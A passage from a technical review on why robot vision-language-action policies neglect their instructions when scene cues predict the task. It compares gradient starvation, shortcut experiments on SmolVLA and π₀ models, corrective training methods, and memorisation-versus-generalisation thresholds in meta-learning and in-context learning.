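The ordinary network probably memorised some of the coloured digits. If the two parts of the training data are the same size, no rule based on colour and shape can exceed 85% accuracy on that data, so the other six points of the network's 91.1% must come from details of individual images.

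Pezeshki and colleagues tested a similar share of exceptions in a larger network, a standard image classifier called ResNet-50. They trained it to distinguish blond from dark hair in 162,000 celebrity portraits in which hair colour correlated with gender. Blond men were the rarest group, with 1,387 images, or 0.85% of the data. The classifier was 94.6% accurate on average but only 40.4% on blond men. A variant of the output penalty raised accuracy on blond men to 83.2%, though it needed four separately tuned settings. A method that uses each training image's group label reached 87.8% on the same group.

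The portraits therefore contained enough information to classify blond men much better than ordinary training did, even with more than a thousand exceptions to learn from. We can't tell from the test accuracies whether the network had memorised the blond men in its training data or got many of them wrong too. Longer training might still have helped if it had got them wrong, but if it had memorised them, they would have contributed almost no gradient.

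### Continuous actions, long training and pretrained networks

The theorems on starvation and competition concern networks that choose among discrete classes. Many robot policies instead predict continuous movements and train on a squared error. In the two-weight example, training on a squared error also starves an input, but only because the inputs are correlated. Pezeshki and colleagues point out that when a linearised network trains on a squared error, training separates into independent directions, each learned at its own rate. If the scene determines how high the arm should lift and the goal independently determines which way it should turn, learning the height quickly does not slow learning the turn.

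With flow matching, part of the error remains even for a perfect network. This remaining error is unrelated to the goal, so on average it doesn't help the network learn about the goal. But it makes individual gradients noisier, which could make a small signal from the goal harder to learn. None of these theorems gives the size of that effect.

Theoretical accounts also disagree about the effect of long training. The linear calculation predicts that a network will eventually learn to use an informative goal, but more training changed nothing in the crescents experiment. *Critical Learning Periods for Multisensory Integration in Deep Networks* (2022) argues that the first phase of training determines how a deep network combines its inputs, so results about the end of training are irrelevant. It also argues that conclusions from wide, shallow networks do not carry over to the deep ones in use.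 It found that early training had lasting effects even when the inputs were pairs of camera views, which are similar and equally informative.

Swapping the goal repeatedly during training could help settle this for robots. If the goal is informative but slow to learn, the policy should master the scene cue first and respond to changed instructions only much later. If early training determines the outcome, the response should stay weak. Starvation also predicts little delay when the scene doesn't reveal the task, because no other input can then remove the error. The high success rate of Lian and colleagues' full model on LIBERO-Goal fits this prediction.

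Finally, the theorems assume that training starts from random or specially arranged weights. Most VLAs start from a pretrained model, often with a randomly initialised action expert attached. The two-weight example shows how much the start can matter when the goal is redundant:

| Starting weights (scene, goal) | Final weights | Goal's share of the output |
|---|---|---|
| 0 and 0 | 0.3 and 0.1 | 10% |
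| 0 and 0.5 | 0.15 and 0.55 | 55% |
| 0 and 1 | 0 and 1 | 100% |

A model that already follows the goal perfectly has no error, so training leaves it unchanged. With slight weight decay, however, all three models drift towards weights of about 0.3 and 0.1, because that is the solution with the smallest weights. Long fine-tuning on redundant data could therefore weaken a dependence on the goal learned in pretraining, even though the training loss hardly changes.

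### Language models that use their prompt less

Something similar can happen in language models, although they begin by using their input. They usually go through instruction fine-tuning, which is further training on pairs of requests and good answers. In *On the loss of context-awareness in general instruction fine-tuning*, Wang, Bai and colleagues (2024) gave eight open models from five families a long irrelevant text with one relevant sentence hidden in it. Most of the models were worse at retrieving that sentence after instruction fine-tuning than before.

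The models had not lost the ability to retrieve keywords. Retrieval improved again when the researchers removed the chat template, the markers that separate the user's text from the model's reply. Llama-2-13B-Chat recovered 95.8% of keywords without the template, up from 92.1% with it. The template also shifted the model's attention (the weights that determine how much each earlier token contributes to the next one) away from the user's text and toward the model's own reply. Manually shifting attention back to the user's text raised recovery from 92.1% to 93.8%, about half the gain from removing the template.

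Wang and colleagues trace this to fine-tuning examples that the model can already answer from pretraining. By their measure, few examples in common fine-tuning datasets depend on the user's text. If the model gives the right answer a probability of 0.98 without using the text, the gradient that could train it to use the text is small, for the same reason as at the fork with the lamp.

Gradient starvation explains why such examples fail to teach a model to use the prompt, but not why a model that already uses the prompt starts to use it less. A vanishing gradient leaves the old weights unchanged, so something else must cause the decline. Weight decay may be responsible. Attention could also be, because attention weights add up to 1, so any increase for the reply takes some away from the user's text.

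To counter the loss, Wang and colleagues marked the fine-tuning examples that depended on the user's text. When the test prompts included the same marker, three models did better on tasks that require the text than models with standard fine-tuning. This suggests that the models had learned when to rely on the text. The share of easy examples in the training data stayed the same, so testing whether those examples cause the decline would require fine-tuning copies of one model on equally large datasets that differ only in how many questions the model could already answer.

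*Beyond Black-Box Interventions* (2025) reports a closer counterpart to the goal swap. The researchers replaced names in a supplied text with others of the same kind, so that the text contradicted what the model had learned in pretraining. Qwen3-8B's accuracy fell from 71% to 56%. The test does not separate the effect of fine-tuning from that of pretraining, where the model learned the competing facts.

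The same researchers then fine-tuned models with an extra loss term that is lower when the model attends more to the contradicting passages. On questions about texts with several altered facts, Llama-3.1-8B's rate of exactly correct answers rose from 22.5% to 87.7%. The full method also filters out irrelevant passages and marks the contradictions, so the training may not account for the whole gain.

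## Do the data alone decide? Policies that differ on the same data

When the goal is redundant, a policy that follows it and a policy that ignores it can both reach the lowest loss. A stronger claim is that any network trained on such recordings will ignore its goal. Researchers can test this by training different networks on the same recordings and then swapping the goal.

### The same recordings, different shortcut rates

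In the viewpoint experiment by Gerigk and colleagues, which follows a design by Xing and colleagues, the robot had to pick up one of two bowls. An episode counted as a shortcut if the gripper first closed nearer to the bowl that matched the camera angle instead of the instruction. The researchers built a second pair of tasks in RoboTwin, in which the robot had to put a cube on a mat to its left or right. In training, the background was brown whenever the cube went left and white whenever it went right.

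The table shows results, averaged over three training runs, for test episodes in which the cue and the instruction conflicted. The viewpoint columns show results for the largest difference in angle.

| Policy | Shortcuts, viewpoint | Successes, viewpoint | Shortcuts, background | Successes, background |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmolVLA | 0% | 10% | 0% | 5% |
| SmolVLA with a random action expert | 17% | 4% | 100% | 0% |
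| SmolVLA with an older backbone | 45% | 4% | 100% | 0% |
| MiniVLA | 100% | 0% | – | – |
| π₀ | 99% | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| π₀.₅ | 100% | 0% | 100% | 0% |

Shortcut rates range from 0% to 100% on identical recordings, so redundancy alone does not settle the outcome.

The clearest comparison is between two versions of SmolVLA with the same architecture, backbone and fine-tuning data. The released version's action expert had already been trained on other robot data, while the other version's was randomly initialised. With the background cue, the released version never attempted the task that matched the background, and the other version always did. The difference therefore came from the action expert's starting weights.

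Chance also played a part. With the viewpoint cue, the copy's shortcut rate averaged 17%, with a standard deviation of 28 points. Two runs near 0% and one near 50% would give about that spread. Gerigk and colleagues nevertheless describe this copy as showing no shortcut behaviour.

They also conclude that the choice of backbone matters. When they replaced SmolVLA's backbone, shortcuts generally became more common, especially with PaliGemma, the backbone of π₀. The version with Qwen2.5-VL also took the shortcut often, although Qwen2.5-VL had the best general benchmark scores of the backbones they compared.

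However, changing the backbone probably also meant replacing the action expert, since the released one had been trained on the original backbone's features. The copy with the random expert is then the fairer baseline. The viewpoint shortcut rate was 28 points higher with the older backbone than in that copy, but with three runs each, the standard error of the difference is about 22 points. With the background cue, both versions took the shortcut every time. There is therefore stronger evidence that the action expert's earlier training affects the shortcut rate than that this backbone does.

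The background affected SmolVLA even though its shortcut rate was 0%. SmolVLA succeeded in 98% of episodes when the background matched the instruction, but in only 5% when they conflicted. The conflict usually prevented it from completing the instructed task, though it did not carry out the wrong task instead.

### Where the cue enters the network

Gerigk and colleagues also measured the cue's influence without running the robot. They took the action expert's final-layer features, h, at the first frame of an episode and compared them with two averages from training. One average, c₍task₎, comes from the requested task with its usual viewpoint. The other, c₍cue₎, comes from the other task, which shares the viewpoint shown in the test. The action margin is

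m = (‖h − c₍task₎‖ − ‖h − c₍cue₎‖) / ‖c₍task₎ − c₍cue₎‖

The margin ranges from −1, when the features match the requested task, to 1, when they match the cue. If the averages are 10 units apart and h is 8 units from the task's average and 2 from the cue's, the margin is 0.6.

Across seven models and three viewpoint differences, the margin and the shortcut rate had a rank correlation of 0.83 (Kendall's tau-b). Leaving ties aside, the case with the larger margin also had the higher shortcut rate in about nine out of ten pairs. The 21 cases are not fully independent because each model appears three times. We also expect features so close to the output to predict the action, so the correlation supports the margin as a measure but doesn't explain why a model follows the cue.

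To look for an explanation, the researchers blocked the action expert's attention to one source at a time, such as the image or the instruction, and recalculated the margin. They did this layer by layer in π₀, SmolVLA and the SmolVLA with the older backbone. In all three, image information moved the features towards the cue in the early layers. In SmolVLA's later layers, the instruction moved them back towards the requested task. This correction was weak or reversed in the models that took the shortcut.

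A second measure, the language share, compares the effects of the two inputs. Let S₍L₎ be how far the features move towards the other task when only the instruction changes, and S₍V₎ how far they move when only the visual cue changes. Then

language share = |S₍L₎| / (|S₍L₎| + |S₍V₎|)

If a policy ignores its goal input, the share is 0. SmolVLA began fine-tuning with a relatively high share, and earlier training on actions raised the starting share in both SmolVLA and π₀. During ordinary fine-tuning, the share rose too little or fell. This fits the two-weight example, where a model that starts with a larger goal weight ends with a larger one.

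The researchers then changed how the models trained on the same recordings. In their method, task scrubbing, a small classifier tries to identify the task from the image features while the visual part of the network learns to make this harder. The classifier's loss joins the action loss with a weight w:

L = L₍action₎ + w L₍task₎

The second term's gradient changes sign before it reaches the visual part, so the term trains the two in opposite directions. For π₀ with the viewpoint cue, the shortcut rate fell from 99% to 0%, and success rose from 0% to 48% on conflicting combinations but barely changed on the original ones. For π₀.₅, the method worked in two of three runs. In the third, the policy still took the shortcut about 90% of the time.

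The researchers chose w partly by its results on conflicting combinations, so the reported improvement may be too high. Still, the same demonstrations produced one π₀ that took the shortcut and one that did not. A new classifier could still identify the task from the image features after training, so the method had not removed the cue. Gerigk and colleagues argue that the features kept changing during training, which made the instruction a steadier signal to learn from. If so, the result fits the idea behind gradient starvation.

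Penalising attention to the image, a more direct intervention, worked less well. It raised the language share above 90% in every model tested, but π₀ still took the shortcut in 68% of conflicting episodes and π₀.₅ in 79%. A high language share therefore does not show that a policy will follow its instruction.

### Does a random action expert cause the problem?

*APT* offers a reason why starting weights should matter. A new action expert has not been trained on either movement or language, so it learns to predict actions from the image. Its gradients then also damage the pretrained vision-language model. To prevent this, *APT* trains on images first, with the vision-language model frozen, and then adds new layers for the instruction in a second stage.

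The main comparison uses the pick-and-place benchmark of Xu and colleagues, where the target is one of four objects, chosen at random. The table gives success rates without and with the first stage. The last column uses knowledge insulation, meaning the vision-language model receives no gradient from the action expert.

| Test | Whole network trains | Vision-language model insulated |
|---|---|---|
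| Familiar objects | 88% → 98% | 90% → 96% |
| New objects | 56% → 84% | 58% → 74% |
| New containers | 66% → 92% | 40% → 90% |
| New objects and surroundings | 34% → 58% | 40% → 62% |

The first stage helped in every test. But a policy that ignored its instruction and picked one of the four objects at random would succeed at most 25% of the time. The network with a random expert achieved 88% on familiar objects, so it must have used its instruction. The larger gains on new objects and containers show better generalisation, but they are little evidence of how a policy comes to ignore its goal.

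In the insulated networks, the first stage also raised success with new containers from 40% to 90%. This casts doubt on the idea that damage to the vision-language model is the main problem, because insulation should have prevented that damage and left the first stage little to improve. The gain must have come from the action expert, perhaps because it had learned the movements better or trained for longer.

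*APT* justifies its two stages by arguing that a vision-only policy can still lower its loss by using language, so the gradient will teach it to use language. This is true only if the instruction adds information, and it is equally true of a network trained in one stage. When the scene reveals the goal, the first stage leaves no error for the instruction to correct. In the two-weight example, a model that has already learned the scene has a scene weight of 1/3 and a goal weight of 0, and further training leaves the goal weight at 0. Training on images first could therefore make a policy neglect a redundant goal even more.

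This conclusion is consistent with SmolVLA's result. SmolVLA's action expert had earlier trained on a diverse set of tasks with their instructions, and Gerigk and colleagues believe this taught it to use language. Pretraining on actions alone would not teach that.

### Shared weights and generated weights

In *DISC*, Ren, Zhou and colleagues attribute the problem to a different part of the design. Most policies process the instruction and the observation with the same weights, so those weights can learn to map the scene to an action without using the instruction. They instead use a hypernetwork, a network that outputs another network's weights. It reads only the instruction and generates a small policy, which sees only the observations. They argue that this rules out the shortcut because task information can reach the policy only through its weights.

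The separation does not guarantee this, because in the corridor with the reliable lamp, the hypernetwork could generate the same policy for "left" and "right", one that turns by the lamp. That policy would have a loss of 0, and the goal input would have no effect. The design may still make this outcome less likely, because a randomly initialised hypernetwork usually generates different weights for different instructions, and training would have to make the resulting policies agree. But the generated policy for "right" would never train on a lit lamp, so the recordings wouldn't determine what it does when the lamp is lit.

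Ren and colleagues tested their design on a real robot with three objects and three containers, all visible in every task, so the scene leaves nine possible tasks, or log₂ 9 ≈ 3.2 bits of uncertainty. Their policy succeeded in 86.4% of trials, compared with 78.5% for Octo, a transformer that processes both inputs with shared weights. Choosing among the nine tasks at random would succeed at most 11% of the time, so Octo must also have relied heavily on its instructions. The researchers report that Octo often reached the correct place but held the gripper at the wrong angle, which seems more like a motor error than an ignored instruction.

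Their simulated results on LIBERO-90, a set of 90 tasks, also don't isolate the effect of separation. Their policy succeeded in 94.3% of trials, compared with 86.6% for the best shared-weight policy of similar size. But two earlier hypernetworks that also keep the instruction apart from the observation scored 69.1% and 46.1%. Their hypernetwork generates weights in several refinement steps, which may account for much of its advantage.

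One result does suggest that a policy neglected its instruction. In two kitchen scenes, the robot had to turn on the stove and then put a frying pan on it. The generated policies succeeded in 92% and 96% of trials, but a fine-tuned π₀.₅ succeeded in only 30% and 60%. In the example Ren and colleagues show, π₀.₅ skipped the stove and placed the pan, as in a related task from the same scene. The policies also differ in size and earlier training, so this comparison doesn't show that shared weights caused the failure. A more direct test would be to train both designs on recordings where the scene reliably predicts the task, then swap the instruction.

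### An instruction that works only as a label

The goal swap by Zhang and colleagues distinguishes two kinds of failure that a success rate would combine. In their test scenes, the original task's target location, the requested object's location in training and its current location were all different. The table shows how often the gripper first closed at each of these locations, excluding the few episodes in which it closed elsewhere.

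| Policy | Episodes | Place of the scene's original task | Requested object's place in training | Requested object itself |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 100 | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| TurboVLA | 100 | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| SmolVLA | 200 | 167 | 30 | 0 |
| π₀-FAST | 200 | 3 | 191 | 0 |
| π₀ | 200 | 0 | 197 | 0 |
| π₀.₅ | 200 | 36 | 157 | 2 |

OpenVLA-OFT and TurboVLA behaved as if they ignored their goal input, while π₀ used the instruction as a label for a memorized movement. This label needs to carry at most 1 bit, because the requested object in these LIBERO tasks was always in one of two places.

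The models had not all trained on the same data. OpenVLA-OFT and TurboVLA were versions for LIBERO-Object, where the scene reveals the task. The π models and SmolVLA were general LIBERO versions, and Zhang and colleagues also tested them on LIBERO-Goal, where a policy needs its instruction. The difference in data could therefore explain why OpenVLA-OFT and TurboVLA followed the scene while the π models did not, but it less easily explains why SmolVLA also followed the scene.

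The three π models all started from PaliGemma and were fine-tuned on the same LIBERO demonstrations, but their earlier robot training differed. When an object moved, attention from its name in the instruction followed it in PaliGemma and π₀.₅, but not in π₀ or π₀-FAST. This difference was already present before LIBERO fine-tuning. According to *APT*, π₀.₅'s earlier training combined robot demonstrations with reasoning data from the internet, which may have helped it keep the link between names and objects.

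The instruction affects π₀.₅ through two routes, which have opposing effects. Image features can incorporate the object's name and pass its location to the action expert, or the action expert can read the instruction directly. In the test with moved objects, blocking the direct route let the arm reach the requested object more often and raised task successes from 15 to 81 out of 200.

Zhang and colleagues then let the action expert read a different object's instruction while the image features still received the correct one. In 16 of the 50 episodes in which the robot should have fetched orange juice, the gripper went to where the other object had been during training. It never went there when the expert read the correct instruction or none. When the expert read the other object's instruction and the image route was blocked as well, the gripper went there in all 50 episodes. An instruction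 that reaches the expert by the direct route can therefore act as a label for a place, regardless of which object is there now.

This doesn't show in familiar scenes because the object is where the label indicates. When the direct route was blocked in the original scenes, the arm still reached the object in 199 of 200 episodes. In a repeat of the test that blocked only the image route, it did so in 213 of 250. The two uses of the instruction were nearly redundant in training, much like the lamp and the instruction in the corridor.

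A policy can also follow both a label and the scene. With both routes from the instruction to the action expert blocked, π₀.₅ still went to the training place in 86 of 200 episodes, and π₀ did so in 128. The moved-object test used each scene's original instruction, so the training place also belonged to the scene's original task, and the image alone must often have been enough to suggest it. The goal swap showed that the instruction can override this default in π₀, but it does so by selecting another remembered place.

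### Making the policy respond more strongly

For a policy that uses its instruction as a label, a stronger response to the instruction can be harmful. Fang and colleagues proposed a correction that compares the movement predicted with the instruction, v, with the movement predicted without it, v₍none₎, and exaggerates the difference:

v₍new₎ = v + w (v − v₍none₎)

When the objects were moved, this correction helped π₀.₅ reach the orange juice more often but reduced its reaches for the alphabet soup from 21 to 5 out of 50. The gripper usually closed on the butter, which was now in the soup's old place.

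Zhang and colleagues instead measure the effect of each route separately. Let v₍image₎ be the change in the predicted movement due to the route through the image, and v₍direct₎ the change due to the direct route. Their correction is

v₍new₎ = v + 5 v₍image₎ − v₍direct₎

Across ten tasks with moved objects, the correction raised the reach rate from 22.0% to 52.6% and the success rate from 16.6% to 40.8%, without changing any weights. Some of the failures therefore came from how π₀.₅ used information it already had. The correction did not help with the barbecue sauce, whose name did not draw attention to the right object, and it barely helped π₀.

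### What counterfactual benchmarks measure

Several benchmarks pair a familiar scene with a counterfactual instruction, meaning one for a feasible task that did not occur with that scene in training. Zhang and colleagues tested π₀.₅ on one of these benchmarks, Fang and colleagues' LIBERO-CF. The policy reached the requested object in 17.7% of episodes and completed the task in 12.3%. Zhang and colleagues' correction raised these rates to 30.9% and 18.2%. Fang and colleagues' correction led to fewer reaches than Zhang and colleagues' did, but a similar success rate of 17.9%.

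The choice of model version can matter more than the method under test. LIBERO-PRO includes a set of tasks in which only the instruction changes. The table compares two evaluations on these tasks, with success rates averaged over the Spatial, Object and Goal suites.

| Policy | As reported in *APT* | As measured by Zhang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 0% | 9.7% |
| π₀ | 0% | 24.7% |
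| π₀.₅ | 0.7% | 29.6% |
| The two-stage policy | 23% or 33%, depending on the version | 30.9% |

The evaluations roughly agree on the two-stage policy but disagree sharply on π₀.₅. *APT* reports that π₀.₅ ignores new instructions while the two-stage policy often follows them, whereas Zhang and colleagues report nearly equal results for the two policies. Differences in fine-tuning or test settings might explain the disagreement, but until someone identifies the cause, the benchmark offers little support for the claim that a random action expert causes policies to ignore instructions.

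An average success rate can also hide how a policy succeeds. In the Object suite, π₀ succeeded 94% of the time on one new request, for the alphabet soup, and 0% on the other nine. The soup was probably in its training position, so π₀ could have succeeded by reaching for a remembered location. Counterfactual instructions test whether a policy responds to language, but unless the named object has moved from its training position, they don't test whether the policy can find it.

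### Why SmolVLA and π₀ trade places

Neither SmolVLA nor π₀ resisted shortcuts better in both studies. SmolVLA had a shortcut rate of 0% in both simulated tests by Gerigk and colleagues, while π₀ followed the viewpoint in 99% of conflicting episodes in the same study. In the goal swap by Zhang and colleagues, SmolVLA followed the scene in 167 of 200 episodes, while π₀ went to the place associated with the instruction in 197 of 200.

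The tests differ, which explains part of the conflict. In the viewpoint test, the requested bowl was still in its training position, so a policy could pass by using the instruction as a label. In the goal swap, the requested object was elsewhere, but SmolVLA used the instruction as a label in only 30 of the 200 swaps. Using the same scoring rule for both tests wouldn't alone remove the disagreement. Under the viewpoint study's rule, which counts attempts at the task that matches the cue, SmolVLA's shortcut rate in the goal swap would be about 84%.

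The training data are a good explanation for why π₀ followed instructions more often in the goal swap than in the viewpoint study. The viewpoint study fine-tuned it on two tasks that the camera angle always distinguished, so it never needed the instruction. The version in the goal swap had probably also been trained on LIBERO-Goal, where it did need the instruction. But the same difference in data should have made SmolVLA follow instructions more often in the goal swap too, and it followed them less often.

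SmolVLA may have had a stronger cue in the goal swap. On a real robot, Gerigk and colleagues trained it to move a cup whose colour matched the task, and it took no shortcuts when they reversed the colours. When a blue towel in the background also identified one of the tasks, its shortcut rate rose to 27.5%. The objects and layout of a LIBERO scene could be an even stronger cue. But in RoboTwin, SmolVLA resisted a background cue that misled π₀ every time, so a cue's strength seems to depend on the network.

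Fine-tuning is the remaining difference. Zhang and colleagues used a released LIBERO version of SmolVLA, while Gerigk and colleagues fine-tuned their own. If ordinary training can lower the language share, as they observed, a longer or different run could have weakened SmolVLA's early advantage. Researchers could test this guess by fine-tuning SmolVLA and π₀ for the same length of time on each dataset and running both goal swaps at regular intervals. If the recordings matter most, the two models should change together when the dataset changes. If the length of training matters, SmolVLA should rely less on the scene at first and more on it later.

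### When the data leave the choice open

Someone who favours the data explanation can reply that architecture matters here only because the recordings leave open whether a policy should follow the scene or the instruction. SmolVLA supports this reply, because it mostly follows the scene when the scene reveals the task but can still use its instruction when it has to. In ordinary tests by Zhang and colleagues, it succeeded in 85.8% of trials on LIBERO-Goal, where policies without instructions succeed about 10% of the time. Octo's success with the nine real-robot tasks also supports the reply.

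Architecture and earlier training still matter when the goal is informative. In the pick-and-place benchmark, where the instruction is informative, π₀ succeeds 26% of the time with familiar objects, while the network in *APT* with a random action expert succeeds 88% of the time. Ignoring the goal raises a policy's loss on informative data, but the network still has to learn what the instruction refers to. If it learns this slowly, or training stops too early, it can perform almost as badly as a policy trained on data where the goal was never needed.

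## Is ignoring the goal the simpler solution? The number and variety of goals

When the scene nearly determines the goal, a goal-blind policy fits the recordings almost as well as one that uses the goal. Xu and colleagues and *APT* argue that training then favors the simpler policy, and that the goal-blind policy is simpler. A paper on meta-learning, which trains a network on many small tasks so that it can learn a new one from a few examples, makes nearly the opposite claim. It argues that a network that ignores its task information may be the more complex one, because its weights have to store every training task.

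### The case that ignoring the goal is simpler

A policy that ignores the goal can reach a loss within a small amount ε of the lowest possible, so Xu and colleagues conclude that training will produce this vision-only policy. They call it simpler because it ignores language. *APT* adds that gradient descent from a randomly initialised action expert is "biased toward this vision-only solution". Neither paper defines simplicity or shows that gradient descent favours simpler policies.

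Elsewhere in the same analysis, Xu and colleagues do relate a model's size to the mutual information between its inputs and its outputs. They use this to argue that a small network is enough to add language to an existing policy. The information splits into two parts:

I(A; S, G) = I(A; S) + I(A; G | S)

The second part is at most ε bits, so by this measure a goal-using policy is at most ε bits larger than a goal-blind one. This difference hardly explains why training would produce a goal-blind policy instead.

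Mutual information is also a poor guide to size. Learning whether a random whole number from 1 to a million is even gives 1 bit of information, and learning whether it is prime gives less. But a program that checks whether a number is prime is longer than one that checks whether it is even.

### Memorising the training tasks

The opposing argument comes from Yin, Tucker and colleagues (2019), in *Meta-Learning without Memorization*. In their setting, each task supplies a few labelled examples, D, and the network must then predict the label y of a new input x from the same task. The examples tell the network which task it faces, much as a goal does for a policy. If ŷ is the prediction and θ the trained weights, complete memorisation means

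I(ŷ; D | x, θ) = 0

Given the input x, the examples D have no effect on the prediction ŷ, just as an ignored goal has no effect on a policy's action. This does harm when the correct answer y depends on the examples much more than the prediction does, that is, when I(y; D | x) is far larger than I(ŷ; D | x, θ).

One of their tasks is to judge from a picture how far an object has turned from its reference position. That position is arbitrary, so a network can only infer it for an unfamiliar object from the examples. But with just 50 objects in training, the network can learn to recognise each one and store its reference position in the weights. It then needs the examples only for new objects, whose reference positions it hasn't stored.

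The network can do this because a single function of the picture solves all the training tasks. Yin and colleagues call tasks mutually exclusive when no single function can solve them all. Designers of image classification tests usually ensure this by shuffling the labels, so that a dog belongs to class 1 in one task and class 3 in the next. The LIBERO-Goal tasks, which share one scene, are also mutually exclusive. Shuffling isn't always possible. For example, designers of a system that suggests drugs for patients can't assign the drugs at random, because the system has to learn the real link between symptoms and drugs.

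Yin and colleagues argue that the memorising network is more complex because it must store what it needs for every training task. In the rotation task, that includes 50 reference positions and a way to tell the objects apart. A network that uses the examples can apply the same comparison to any number of objects.

### Charging the network for what it stores

To discourage memorisation, Yin and colleagues add a penalty on the information in the weights. They draw each weight from a bell curve whose mean μ and spread σ the network learns, and charge for its divergence from a standard bell curve. In bits, one weight costs

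log₂(1/σ) + (σ² + μ² − 1) / (2 ln 2)

A weight with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 is pure noise and adds nothing to the penalty, while one with mean 1 and standard deviation 0.1 adds about 3.3 bits. The penalty applies only to weights that don't adapt to the examples, so the network can use the examples freely.

They tested the penalty on two methods. MAML adapts a network to the examples with a few steps of gradient descent. A conditional neural process (CNP) summarises the examples and passes the summary to the network as an extra input, so it is more like a goal-conditioned policy than MAML is. In the classification tests below, each class kept the same label throughout training, so a network could memorise the labels.

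| Test on new objects or classes | Method | Without the penalty | With the penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rotation of an object (squared error) | CNP | 8.48 | 2.89 |
| Rotation of an object (squared error) | MAML | 5.39 | 2.26 |
| 20 handwritten characters, one example each (accuracy) | MAML | 7.8% | 83.3% |
| Five kinds of photograph, one example each (accuracy) | MAML | 26.3% | 43.6% |
| Five kinds of photograph, five examples each (accuracy) | MAML | 41.6% | 53.8% |

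In the character test, the ordinary network classified 99.2% of the training images correctly before adapting to any examples. With the penalty, this figure fell to 5%, which is chance. But in the photograph test with five examples, the ordinary network scored only 21% before adapting, also close to chance. It was not memorising, and the penalty still raised its accuracy by 12 points, so the penalty must have other benefits.

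A test with sine curves isolates the role of redundancy. The network had to infer a curve's height from sample points, and both methods did this easily. Given an extra input that identified the height, both methods memorised the training curves instead. On new curves, the CNP's error was about 0.9 without the penalty and 0.1 with it.

These results show that networks memorise, but they don't settle which solution is simpler. In the rotation task, some runs memorised and others used the examples, depending partly on the random initialisation. The memorising networks had lower training error. If they also stored more information, that did not stop ordinary training from reaching them. But the result doesn't show that training reached them because they were simpler, since their lower error could also explain it.

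Even within meta-learning, researchers disagree about which solution is simpler. In *Meta-Regularization by Enforcing Mutual-Exclusiveness*, Pan, Rajak and Shrivastava (2021) say the simplest way to solve all the tasks is with a single function. Their remedy works regardless of which solution is simpler, because it directly rewards the network for representing different tasks differently. They report an accuracy gain of about 36% on handwritten characters.

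### Inputs used and information stored

Xu and colleagues count the inputs a policy uses, while Yin and colleagues measure the information it stores, so both can be right about the same policy. Suppose an operator records 3,000 rooms, each with its own arbitrarily chosen task. A policy that ignores the goal needs only the image, but it has to store the task for every room. A policy that uses the goal can read the task from that second input instead of storing it.

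Nobody has shown that gradient descent minimises either quantity. When the plain linear model is trained from zero, gradient descent finds the smallest weights that fit the data, and these still use the goal a little. The size of the weights is a third measure of simplicity. The version with squared parameters barely uses the goal input by the end of training, but only because of how the weights grow.

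The amount of stored information also depends on where we measure it. Yin and colleagues also tried penalising the information that passes through the network's internal features, but this sometimes failed to prevent memorisation. They suspect the network passed on only its finished prediction, which takes few bits to transmit even if the function that computes it is complicated.

### When storing becomes more expensive than reading

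Suppose for the moment that training did prefer the policy that stores fewer bits. Each scene has one of 16 equally likely tasks, so storing its task takes 4 bits. A mechanism for reading the goal takes 10,000 bits, however many scenes there are. Storage is cheaper as long as

4 × (number of scenes) < 10,000

| Scenes | Bits to store every task | Bits to read the goal |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 400 | 10,000 |
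| 2,500 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| 10,000 | 40,000 | 10,000 |

A policy that ignores the goal is simpler than one that uses it when there are fewer than 2,500 scenes, as Xu and colleagues say, but more complex when there are more, as Yin and colleagues say.

The numbers are invented, but they show what the answer depends on. A pretrained vision-language model can already read, so connecting that ability to the actions might take only 400 bits. Reading the goal would then be simpler than memorizing the list once there were more than 100 scenes. But if the camera angle identifies the task in every scene, one short rule replaces the whole list, and adding scenes never makes reading the goal the simpler solution.

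The calculation also assumes that the goal is redundant. If it isn't, ignoring it adds to the loss, which we can also measure in bits. When the drawer matches the task in 99% of runs, ignoring the instruction adds 0.081 bits at each turn. After about 124,000 runs, the total reaches 10,000 bits, enough to offset the bits needed for the reading mechanism.

### Thresholds in in-context learning

As the number of tasks grows, small transformers switch from storing tasks in their weights to reading the task from their input. The evidence comes from in-context learning, in which a network works out its task from examples in the prompt without changing its weights.

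An experiment in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* (Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) closely resembles the break-even example. The prompt lists several items with their labels, then repeats one item without its label, and the network has to supply the missing label. Each item keeps the same label throughout training, so the network can either find the label in the prompt or recall it from its weights. If it recalls every label, it doesn't need the ones in the prompt. The networks relied on recall when there were few different items in training and used the prompt when there were many.

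Wurgaft and colleagues explain the switch as a trade-off between a solution's loss and its complexity. Their formula has three adjustable parameters and closely predicts the networks' outputs, including in conditions they did not use to fit it. However, they assume a preference for simple solutions. The good fit is evidence that such a preference describes these networks, but it doesn't explain how gradient descent produces the preference.

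Nguyen and Reddy (2024) propose an explanation in *Differential learning kinetics govern the transition from memorization to generalization*. In their small transformer, the parts that memorise and the parts that use the prompt learn almost independently, so the outcome depends on which learns faster. Adding items slows memorisation, and past a threshold the model learns to use the prompt instead. Near that threshold, training ends at one solution or the other, with little in between.

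*Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* (2026) supports the view that how quickly a network memorises is independent of how quickly it learns the general solution. One change to training made a network memorise sooner without affecting how quickly a network trained on many tasks learned the general solution. Another delayed the general solution but not memorisation. If a network keeps whichever solution it learns first, much as in gradient starvation, more goals favour the general solution because they take longer to memorise, whether or not the network has the capacity to memorise them.

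*Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression* (Raventós, Paul and colleagues, 2023) reports the best-known threshold. Each prompt contained up to 16 examples of a linear rule with eight coefficients, and the network predicted the next value. The researchers varied the number of different rules in training and compared the network with two ideal predictors, one optimal for the training rules alone and one optimal when any rule is possible. The threshold lay between 2¹⁴ and 2¹⁵ rules, or roughly 16,000 and 33,000. Below it, more data per rule moved the network towards the predictor for the training rules, while above it, more data per rule moved the network towards the predictor for any rule, even though the other would have had a lower training loss.

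Larger networks had a higher threshold. This fits the idea that storage is limited, but fits the speed explanation equally well if larger networks memorise faster. Weight decay lowered the threshold, as we'd expect if memorising requires larger weights.

The thresholds differ between networks. A smaller transformer in the same study had a threshold of about 2,900 rules. *Asymptotic theory of in-context learning by linear attention* (2024) analyses a simplified network and puts the transition where the number of training rules equals the number of coefficients, which would be eight here. *Pretrain-Test Task Alignment Governs Generalization in In-Context Learning* (2025) finds that this transition remains when the training tasks have more structure, and that it doesn't depend on the test tasks.

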